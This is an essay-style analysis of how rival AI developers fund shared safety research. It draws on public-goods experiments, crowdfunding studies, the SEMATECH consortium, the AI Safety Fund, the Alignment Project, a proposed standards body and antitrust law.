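The Jena experiments also included pairs in which success was worth 24 to one partner and 16 to the other. A total effort of e gave the project a √(e/22) probability of success, and each unit of effort cost the partner who supplied it 1. A partner who values success at v gains from adding effort only until the total reaches v²/88, which is 6.5 for the higher valuation and 2.9 for the lower. In the equilibrium for a single round, the partner with the higher valuation therefore supplies all the effort and earns about 6.5 on average, while the other earns 8.7 without contributing.

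This prediction depends on each partner adjusting its effort to what it expects from the other. Crosetto and colleagues found that people's effort stayed much the same when their beliefs about their partner's effort changed. It is therefore doubtful that the partner with the higher valuation would make up for everything the other failed to do.

In the climate game, the rich players had more at stake because they had more savings to lose. In successful groups, they paid much more than the poor in the free rounds, so every player had paid about €20 and kept about €20 by the end. If nobody had paid anything after round 3, a rich player could have expected to keep €20 and a poor one €14. On average, the rich gained nothing from success and the poor gained about €6 each. The gains are split the same way in Compte and Jehiel's model, where the firm with more at stake pays the full amount the project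 is worth to it.

But the players seem to have reached this division differently from the firms in the model. In the model, the firm with more at stake pays second because the other has less to lose by waiting. In the experiment, the rich players in successful groups began early, paying an average of €3.17 in round 4, compared with €2.06 in failing groups. Fairness is a more likely reason than pressure, since 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich agreed in a questionnaire afterwards that the rich should pay more.

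When the rich held back, the poor did not make up the difference. In the unequal groups that failed, the rich paid an average of €12.83 each and the poor paid €18.17, €12 of which was forced. The average total was €93, €27 short of the target. The rich could then expect to keep about €13.60 each and the poor about €10.90, which was less than they could have expected if everyone had stopped paying after round 3.

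The rich do not always contribute more in unequal groups. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players in unequal groups randomly received between €20 and €60, and those with less contributed disproportionately. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. In the Magdeburg experiment, the poor had less because they had already paid, which may have given them a stronger case for asking the rich to contribute more. A small developer that has already paid for earlier safety work might have a similar case with its larger partners, but small size alone might not give it one.

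No experiment appears to have tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction directly. A test would need two players who know each other's valuations, take turns making irrevocable payments towards a fixed cost, and lose something with each turn of delay. Duffy and colleagues' players were identical and paid simultaneously. The Magdeburg players differed in wealth, but also paid simultaneously and lost nothing by waiting. Crosetto and colleagues used unequal valuations, but their players could not see each other's effort and were not building up a total.

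Experiments on the order of moves have mixed results. Duffy and colleagues list three that found no increase in contributions when people moved in turn instead of simultaneously, and two that found more cooperation. One of those two, by Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport (1990), concerned threshold projects. Suppose five firms decide in turn whether to make a fixed payment, three payments complete the project, and each firm would rather pay than lose the project. By backward induction, the first two firms will keep their money and the last three will pay. Moving in sequence helps to complete the project because the last three firms know it depends on them, but it also means they pay for all of it.

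None of these experiments isolates what the last contributor earns. In the climate game, a late payment costs no more than an early one, so the last contributor does worse only if it pays more in total. If two players have each paid €20 and one adds the missing €4, that player keeps €16 and the other keeps €20. The player who adds the €4 still does better than if the group had failed. In Sarkar's experiment, the last contributor has the advantage because later payments cost less. A developer asked to complete a joint fund should therefore look at its share of the total rather than whether it pays last.

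### Refunds and bonuses

The groups that failed in these climate experiments did not get their money back. A developer risks less by contributing first if there is a refund rule. Suppose a facility costs 100, each of the four developers is asked for 25, and the facility is worth 40 to each of them if finished and nothing otherwise. Without refunds, a developer risks 25 to get 40, so it should pay only if it thinks there is at least a 62.5% chance that the other three will pay. A refund rule would return its 25 if they didn't.

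Charles Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, tested a money-back guarantee in the laboratory and found that it helped groups complete their projects, especially when the target was high. However, a refund does not stop a firm from pledging 10 and hoping the others will pledge 30 each. It also leaves an equilibrium in which nobody pledges, since a single pledge of 25 achieves nothing.

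In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy for this, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser returns each pledge with a bonus if the project fails. Suppose the bonus is 2 and each developer can pledge either 25 or nothing. A developer gains 15 by pledging if the other three pledge and 2 if they do not. Pledging is better in both cases, so the equilibrium in which nobody pledges disappears. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021) tested a related scheme in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. They offered the bonus only to early contributors, which also gives people a reason not to wait, and more projects reached their targets.

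Refunds can also discourage the last payment a group needs. Suppose a player in the climate game has paid €20 of its €40, the group is €4 short, and failure carries a 50% risk of losing whatever money the player has left. Without refunds, paying the €4 leaves the player with €16, while failure leaves it with €10 on average. With a refund, failure would leave it with €20 on average, so it would refuse to pay. If the risk were 90%, failure would leave it with only €4 on average even with the refund, and it would still pay. Refunds are therefore safest when developers would lose a lot if the research went unfunded.

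An outside donor could pay the bonus. In the example with four developers, this would cost the donor at most 6, because the donor owes the bonus only if at least one developer does not pledge. Some developers might pledge only because they expect the fund to fail and want the bonus. But pledges are binding, so if all four pledge for this reason, the facility gets built and the donor pays nothing.

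## Field data from fundraising drives and industry research consortia

Refund rules are also common outside the laboratory. On the website Kickstarter, people pledge money to a creative or commercial project, and Kickstarter collects the pledges only if the total reaches the target by a closing date. Each campaign is therefore a subscription game played with real money. However, the creator usually promises backers a product in return, so many backers are customers as much as donors.

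### Giving near the target and the deadline

Crowdfunding pledges often arrive in a burst at the start, when creators ask friends and relatives for support. They then slow, and sometimes surge again just before the deadline. *Does my contribution to your crowdfunding project matter?* (Kuppuswamy and Bayus, 2017) argues that people give when they think their pledge will make a difference. In a large study of Kickstarter, Kuppuswamy and Bayus found that support rises as a project approaches its target and drops significantly once it reaches the target. The rise is steeper if the deadline is close, the target is small or the project had little early support.

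This fits the theory of threshold projects, but the effect comes mainly from the target, and a close deadline strengthens it. Creators choose their own deadlines, so we can't tell from the study what the same projects would have raised with a week less.

*Prosocial Goal Pursuit in Crowdfunding* (Dai and Zhang, 2019) uses data recorded every 30 minutes on 28,591 Kickstarter projects. According to UCLA Anderson Review, projects took 2.39 times as long to go from 100% to 105% of their target as from 95% to 100%. In categories where backers' wish to help was one standard deviation above average, they took 2.92 times as long.

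The slowdown is hard to explain if backers only want the product. Someone who wants a new board game should find it at least as attractive once the project is certain to go ahead. Dai and Zhang conclude that some backers also want to help the creator succeed. Other causes could contribute, such as the cheapest rewards having sold out by then.

Publicity is harder to rule out. Li and Wang, in *Threshold Effects on Backer Motivations in Reward-Based Crowdfunding*, studied 1,058 successful projects and found that the number of backers and the number of Facebook shares both rose sharply in the few hours before a project reached its target. The shares may have brought in new backers, or backers may have shared the project because it was close to its target.

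A surge is also likely even if nobody pays attention to the target, because a project is more likely to reach its target when pledges are coming in quickly. Suppose a project receives nine pledges in a busy hour and one in a quiet hour, and the two kinds of hour are equally common. The pledge that reaches the target then has a 90% chance of falling in a busy hour. This affects Dai and Zhang's comparison less, because a random burst is about as likely to speed up the 5% after the target as the 5% before it.

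An organiser of a joint research fund should therefore not set a low target and hope to exceed it. If developers behave like Kickstarter backers, contributions will slow as soon as the fund reaches its target.

### A large donor who gives in steps

Some campaigns have a donor who cares more about the project's success than about the product. *Aiming for the Goal* (Deb, Öry and Williams, 2024) models a campaign with many buyers and one such donor, who can give at any time. The buyers do not know how much the donor values success, and each hesitates to pledge to a campaign that may fail.

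Suppose a buyer gains 2 if the project succeeds, but making a pledge takes effort worth 0.5. The buyer will pledge only if the chance of success is at least 25%. If buyers put the chance at 20%, nobody pledges, and the campaign fails even if enough buyers are interested. A gift from the donor reduces the amount still missing and shows that the donor is serious. If this raises the buyers' estimate to 30%, they start to pledge.

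The donor does not want to cover the whole gap at the start, because the buyers might have paid part of it. But if the donor waits until the last day, the buyers may have given up. Giving in steps, in response to the campaign's progress, avoids both problems. Deb and colleagues show that the buyers and the donor all benefit on average when the donor can signal this way, although the two sides would prefer different equilibria. They also fitted the model to Kickstarter data to estimate how much the signals help.

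Whether a philanthropist should copy this donor depends on what non-payers receive. Boudreau, Jeppesen and colleagues argue that crowdfunding resembles voluntary contributions to a public good, but Deb and colleagues stress in an early version of their paper that only buyers get the product. An AI developer that leaves the funding to the donor can still use the research if it is published, so a donor to a joint safety fund would usually still do better to commit a fixed sum at the start.

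### Seed money and refunds by post

*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) tested fixed sums of this kind in a field experiment. List and Lucking-Reiley wrote on behalf of a new environmental research centre to 3,000 households in central Florida that had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to buy the centre a $3,000 computer.

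The letters stated that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Half of them also promised to return the donations if the group fell short, while the other half said the centre would spend the money on other things.

| Seed money | Still needed | Raised without refund promise | Raised with refund promise | Share of households giving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% |
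| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% |

Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% increased donations more than fivefold. More households gave, and the average gift rose from about $15 to $40. The refund promise increased donations by 21%, entirely through larger gifts.

In theory, seed money works by shrinking the funding gap until someone would fill it alone, so that zero giving is no longer an equilibrium. But donations rose gradually with seed money, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump from nothing to full funding at some level. Seed money also had a similar effect with and without refunds, even though a refund promise should remove the zero-giving equilibrium by itself and make seed money unnecessary.

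List and Lucking-Reiley therefore suggest other explanations. Donors may take seed money as a sign that the project is good, as in a model by the economist Lise Vesterlund, or as a hint about how much to give. A developer with its own safety researchers can judge a proposal directly, so it should rely less than a household does on seed money as a sign of quality.

The results also show that these methods can cost an organiser money. Two of the three groups with a refund promise missed their targets, so the centre kept only $1,775 from them, compared with $2,492 from the groups without the promise. And the extra $1,700 of seed money raised average donations by only about $1,340 per group. Seed money pays for itself here only if someone else provides it. (The experiment says nothing about deadlines, since every household had the same one, at the end of the tax year.)

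### How SEMATECH collected its dues

Research consortia are a closer match for AI developers than households are, because households do not compete with each other. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*, US firms formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994. The most prominent was SEMATECH, which 14 American chip-makers founded in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology after losing market share to Japanese companies.

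Tech Monitor reported that the chip-makers' trade association would initially try to raise $125 million a year from members, at 1% of each member's sales, if the government matched it. The final arrangement was similar but smaller, with a total budget of about $200 million a year instead of $250 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

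The Department of Defense could pay up to $100 million a year, but public money could not exceed half of the consortium's funding. By the end of 1991, members had contributed $393 million and the department's research agency $370 million, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Because these amounts were nearly equal, a dollar of unpaid dues could also have cost the consortium a dollar of public money.

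SEMATECH also reserved some benefits for members. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with its help could not sell it to outsiders for a year, and members had exclusive use of its other results for two years. These benefits were club goods in the sense used earlier for safety research. The consortium suspended the equipment rule in late 1991 after strong criticism from suppliers and outsiders, but members could still buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

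### The members that left

SEMATECH members could leave after giving two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from developing manufacturing processes and towards paying equipment suppliers. Spending on projects with suppliers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, which supports their complaint.

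Free-riding could also explain the departures. Better equipment eventually reaches every chip-maker, and the first two firms left within months of the end of the one-year equipment rule. But LSI Logic and Harris, which had both joined for the manufacturing research, told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. A firm that finds the research less useful will leave even if it doesn't want to free-ride, so the timing alone cannot show whether free-riding caused the departures.

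SEMATECH's two-year notice period may have mattered as much as its dues formula. It gave the other members time to adjust, and none of them had to leave first for fear that the others were about to, as some people did in the laboratory partnerships.

### Less duplication or more free-riding?

Irwin and Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies, using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 firms, including six of the 14 members. Members' spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' spending rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After allowing for each firm's age and usual spending and for industry-wide changes, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending, including dues, by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales, or about $300 million a year for the members in the sample.

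SEMATECH might have affected its members' research spending in two ways. If it committed them to research that they would otherwise have left to each other, their total spending should have risen by up to 1% of sales. If it let them share research that each had been doing separately, their spending should have fallen. The estimates fit the second possibility better.

Their model shows how large the saving could be. A member's useful research is

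own research + θ × (dues from all members + government match)

where θ is how much of its own research one dollar of consortium research can replace. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles it, the consortium spends an amount equal to 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales without losing any useful research. After it pays its dues, its total spending is lower by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4% implies that θ is about 0.09. So each dollar the consortium spent would have replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14.

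Free-riding could produce the same fall in spending, because a member might drop a project in the hope that a rival will do it and the results will leak out. If members only stopped duplicating each other's work, each would know as much as before and its productivity would not suffer, whereas free-riding would leave some useful research undone. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but it varied too much from year to year to show any effect.

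Profit data are not much more informative. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms, as expected if members shared research, but this increase is several times the estimated saving on research, so most of it must have had another cause.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, question even the fall in spending. They obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. One estimate of the fall, published as about 1 percentage point, was almost zero when they recalculated it. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. When they added 46 firms and five more years of data, the estimates were still imprecise and varied a good deal depending on the firms and method used. They still conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

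They also argue that a fall in spending does not show what kind of research the consortium did. As in the theory of competing firms, companies that coordinate their research may choose to do less of it if little of it leaks to rivals. Sharing can also raise spending. If two firms split the cost of a project's early stages, each may find it worthwhile to pay for a final stage it would otherwise have abandoned. And if sharing makes the industry more profitable, new firms may enter and do their own research.

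Less duplication seems the more likely explanation for any fall in members' research spending. The dues formula left members little room to free-ride on each other's contributions, and SEMATECH placed no limits on the research they did elsewhere. When Irwin and Klenow asked members about the effect on their total research spending, only five answered. Three reported no effect, and two said the consortium had made their research more efficient and let them spend less. However, firms are unlikely to describe themselves as free-riders.

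Companies outside SEMATECH had the clearest opportunity to free-ride. Flamm and Wang describe a 1996 dissertation in which John Horrigan studied how share prices responded to the consortium's technical announcements. He found some evidence that non-members gained. Among members, companies that both made and used chips, such as IBM, gained strongly, while those that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, gained little. One possible reason is that competition passed much of the saving on to chip buyers, which would lower the valuation of a firm that only sells chips.

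### When the public money stopped

In 1992 the government's five-year commitment was about to end, and GAO asked members whether they would pay more if the federal share fell from $100 million to $80 million, a gap of about $1.7 million per member. Ten of the 12 remaining members indicated they would not. Several said they would have to take the money from their own research. Only Motorola expected the members to find a solution.

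Congress extended the funding, which ended in 1996. The members then continued to pay, and according to Flamm and Wang they paid more than they had during the subsidy. Their answers in 1992 therefore predicted their behavior poorly. The firms had an obvious reason to sound unwilling while the government was deciding whether to keep paying, like the firm in the turn-taking game that announces it will never pay more than half. Similar caution is warranted when an AI developer says it will contribute only if a government does.

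The subsidy may still have been necessary at the beginning. The Defense Department's research agency told GAO that many experts in 1987 had expected the consortium to fail because the companies could not cooperate. By 1996 the members had worked together for nine years and could judge whether the dues were worth paying.

In a second consortium, rival chip-makers paid for shared research even without an American subsidy. In the mid-1990s SEMATECH began a project with foreign companies to develop equipment for larger silicon wafers, and in 1998 it set up International SEMATECH for similar work. The exact dues were secret, but Semiconductor Digest put the combined budget at about $80 million for 15 companies, or a little over $5 million each. Samsung and LG stayed out, but a manager of the wafer project said both would have taken part if they had not been in financial difficulty.

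Membership did not last indefinitely. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) lists ten companies that had withdrawn from SEMATECH, including Qualcomm and LSI.

Chip-makers have been less willing to pay for basic research. They set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982 to fund work at universities, and it later supported a group of research centres there. But the National Academies found that industry was generally less inclined to fund basic research, even though the chip industry spent 14% of its sales on research and development in 2000. Testing tools for AI models resemble SEMATECH's equipment projects, while open problems in alignment are closer to the basic research that companies tend to leave to others.

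### How AI safety research differs

SEMATECH set contributions by formula, so its members did not have to agree each year on who would pay what. The formula required only sales figures, whereas the turn-taking models assume that each firm knows what the research is worth to the others. Irwin and Klenow point out that members would have contributed almost nothing without a minimum. AI developers could adopt a similar formula, but with SEMATECH's maximum, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay only 0.15% of it.

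The consortium also had no final round of contributions. Its deadlines were for technical goals. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, lists the target of making circuits 0.35 microns wide by 1993. The five-year limit applied only to the public money. Members expected to deal with each other again after every payment, but contributors to a one-off safety fund with a closing date may not.

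Chip-makers could also measure what they were getting for their dues. GAO reports that the share of working chips on a wafer, a standard measure of manufacturing quality, rose from 60% to 84% in the United States between 1986 and 1991. Advanced Micro Devices expected to get back twice what it paid, and NCR said it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner. These are the companies' own estimates, but managers could compare them with the dues. An AI developer can similarly measure how much staff time a shared testing tool saves, but not how many accidents a safety method prevented. Its managers will therefore find it harder to justify paying for the method and to tell when they should stop.

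SEMATECH could reward its members by keeping results from their rivals, including foreign ones. It turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States. Withholding results works against the purpose of research that prevents catastrophic accidents, because each developer is safer when its rivals use the results too. A safety consortium could instead reward members with influence over what it studies, which non-members would lack even if it published everything.

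## The record of jointly funded AI safety research

AI developers have built nothing on the scale of SEMATECH. Rival companies have paid into two research funds, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and three of those companies are planning a standards body that would also need money. Neither fund collects dues by formula. OpenAI's $7.5 million to the Alignment Project is the only cash payment whose size a developer has made public.

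### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Their philanthropic partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, grants went only to research on models that companies had already deployed, and the findings were to appear on the fund's website. These terms made most of the results a public good, because those who had not paid into the fund could read them too.

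Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* reports that the AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The fund invited the first group to apply. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it chose the second group from over 100 proposals after a call in late 2024. The second awards came about a year after that call. A change of administrator may have contributed to the delay, since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing and the Forum then took over.

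The whole fund is $12 million, according to the annual report. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million, minus running costs. In the same report, the director's letter gives the total allocated as more than $10 million, and the amount beyond the two rounds could be administration or smaller grants. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

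The Forum lists the supporters but not how much each gave. The four companies paid less than $3 million each on average, because philanthropists contributed part of the $12 million. SEMATECH's 14 members paid an average of $28 million each over roughly its first four years. They were developing factory processes, which cost far more than tests of AI models, so the gap does not show that AI companies care less about their joint project.

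There is also no clear sign that anyone added money to the fund later. The early announcements put it at "over $10 million" and the annual report at $12 million. The difference could reflect a small later gift, but both figures probably describe the same money, because the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still gave the older one in August 2026. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and have seats on its board, but the Forum does not list either as a supporter of the fund. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no news of the fund after December 2025.

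The grants have produced tools that any developer could use. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can obtain it. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but has to complete a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. If reviewers restrict access to work like this for safety reasons, it becomes excludable, and the fund could in principle reserve it for developers that paid.

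In March 2025 the Forum's members also agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. This information is closer to a club good, though Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Canadian and British public agencies, several philanthropic funders, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS and Anthropic provided computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's notice *The Alignment Project* lists typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

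In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants and £12 million of new money, which brought total funding to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was about a fifth of the total, enough for roughly 12 grants of average size. Microsoft also contributed, but the department did not say how much.

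OpenAI accepted terms that gave it no control over the research. Business Today reports that a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant and that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were selected. The payment would let the institute support more of the projects it had already vetted. OpenAI could therefore see roughly what its money would buy, unlike a developer that pays when a fund launches.

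OpenAI paid about seven months after the first backers, but it was not a last contributor in the sense of the turn-taking models. The institute had announced no target for OpenAI's payment to complete and could have awarded fewer grants without the money, so the governments, companies and charities that went first could not force OpenAI to cover a shortfall. Their £15 million could even have reduced what OpenAI gave, as in Varian's model of sequential giving, but nobody knows what OpenAI would have given otherwise.

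The British government announced the new contributions on the closing day of an international AI summit in India. A company that paid a month later would have attracted less attention, so the timing may have had more to do with publicity than with the research. This is a single case, but it suggests that organisers could use public events as deadlines even when the research has no deadline of its own.

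The project's website named no new donors in June 2026, and in August the UK AI Security Institute still gave the total as over £27 million. Neither Google nor Meta appears among the backers in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, though they may still have contributed to shared research in other ways. Google DeepMind, for example, released interpretability tools for free in December 2025, which also helped its rivals. Amazon is missing from the AI Safety Fund's supporters but contributed to this project through AWS, so anyone who counted only one of the two funds would misjudge at least one company.

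Some developers support outside research on their own. Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to people studying the safety of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits are easier to justify to shareholders than cash because they probably cost the company less than their face value and may win it customers, but researchers can't use them to pay salaries.

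Philanthropic funding is large compared with either joint fund. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. The whole Alignment Project is worth about the same at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's payment. Stan adds that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on two AI companies going public. A developer that expects this money has less reason to pay, because outside grants can displace a firm's own spending.

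### A standards body with no published budget

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

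Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight. 李 describes how this changed in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, based on reporting by The Information. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

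The proposed body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, define what the companies' existing safety promises require, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should run its own tests. That decision could affect the budget more than any other, because large-scale testing requires expensive computing power and specialists, while a committee that writes standards costs much less.

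The founders also had not decided who would belong. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

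As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a budget or a list of members. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and seven other companies signed a declaration that includes a promise to develop common technical standards, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed. Cohere's signature suggests that it objects more to who controls the rules than to shared standards.

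### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law could discourage developers from funding research together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms.

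Joint research is among the easier cases under antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual harm, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

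The limit on damages matters even if a lawsuit is unlikely. In the testing facility example, each developer pays 25 and gains 15. Suppose these amounts are in millions of dollars, and each developer sees a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit over $100 million in harm. With triple damages, the expected cost is $15 million, equal to the gain. With single damages, it is $5 million, and the project remains worthwhile.

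But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. If developers agreed to delay their models until a safety problem was solved, a court could see this as competitors agreeing to sell less. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on roughly these grounds, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, The Korea Times, 2026). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

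The law restricts developers' agreements on when to release models much more than their agreements to fund research. Four developers can fund an evaluation method together with little legal risk. If the method is late, each can postpone its own release, but agreeing to postpone together is legally risky. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not, so the firms may release their models before the research they paid for is ready.

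Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who compared regulation combined with an exemption to "moat-digging", which means keeping competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

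Uncertainty about antitrust law can still deter a cautious company from collaborating. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for low-risk agreements. Felstead suggests fear of scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance, and its current antitrust chief has offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, lawyers and economists were still debating whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities would need special protection.

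This uncertainty poorly explains the small payments to the two existing funds, because both funds pay independent researchers through an administrator and neither requires the companies to coordinate their products. It better explains why developers do little joint research on unreleased models, which the AI Safety Fund's terms also exclude.

### Thresholds and sunk payments in practice

The existing funds resemble the continuous good more than the threshold project. The standards body could turn out differently.

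| Question | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Planned standards body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a funding threshold? | None announced | None announced | Likely if it runs its own tests |
| Do contributors get refunds? | No refund rule announced | No refund rule announced | Unknown |
| Are firms' payments public? | No | Only OpenAI's | No budget yet |
| Is there a closing date for payments? | None announced | None announced | Launch hoped for by early 2027 |

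More money lets either fund make more grants, and no single company's payment decides whether the programme goes ahead. In theory, this removes the main selfish reason to pay late. It also makes instalment plans like Marx and Matthews' less useful, since those rely on benefits jumping when the project is completed. Individual projects do have thresholds, because a team that needs £500,000 may achieve little with £50,000, but the administrators take this into account when they choose whom to fund.

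An extra dollar is also worth less if a fund is slow to spend. The AI Safety Fund still had unspent money two years after its launch, so a company that gave more in 2024 might only have added to the balance. Extra money might still have been useful, given the number of rejected proposals. If another 20 of them deserved grants of the average second-round size, funding them would have cost about $9.5 million, several times what was left. There is no public information on how many deserved funding.

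Cash payments to both funds are probably sunk, since neither fund has announced that donors can take back what remains. A company that pledges computing time, by contrast, uses up nothing until a researcher runs an experiment, so it could reduce its contribution halfway through unless a contract prevents it. Such a pledge is therefore closer to the revisable pledges in Kamada and Kandori's model than to an irreversible instalment.

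### What the payments reveal about valuations

If a company pays $3 million, we can infer that it expected at least $3 million in benefits. But these include publicity, influence and goodwill from governments, so the company may have valued the research itself at less. We also can't infer a maximum from the payment, because a firm that values a method at $50 million may pay only $3 million if it expects others to pay the rest.

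The number of firms that paid is more informative. In the example of the two developers with benefits of 60 ln G and 30 ln G, only the firm with the higher valuation paid. With four such firms, the model predicts that only the one with the highest valuation pays, unless several tie for the highest, yet four companies supported the AI Safety Fund. They might have had fixed safety budgets, as in the example from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model in which both firms contributed. They might also have wanted the publicity, or agreed that each founder should pay something.

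An agreement seems the most likely of these. The four companies had founded the Forum together a few months earlier and deal with each other constantly, so the others would easily have noticed if one refused to pay. Amazon and Meta joined after the original round of contributions, when there may have been no similar expectation. The Forum does require members to show a clear intention to contribute to its own work. Its revenue rose from $2 million in its 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, but the Forum does not say how much came from new members.

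OpenAI explained its grant to the Alignment Project by saying that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing, while outside teams can explore ideas that do not fit a company's plans. If these are its real reasons, OpenAI values the project for work it would not do itself, and the grant probably displaces little of its internal spending. However, a company has an obvious interest in describing its gifts this way.

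### Which end dates developers face

The nearest fixed dates come from a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

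The accord's dates are public, but they are too close to serve as a deadline for funding new joint research. Eight weeks is not enough time to choose grantees, let alone for them to finish anything, so the companies will have to apply safety methods that already exist.

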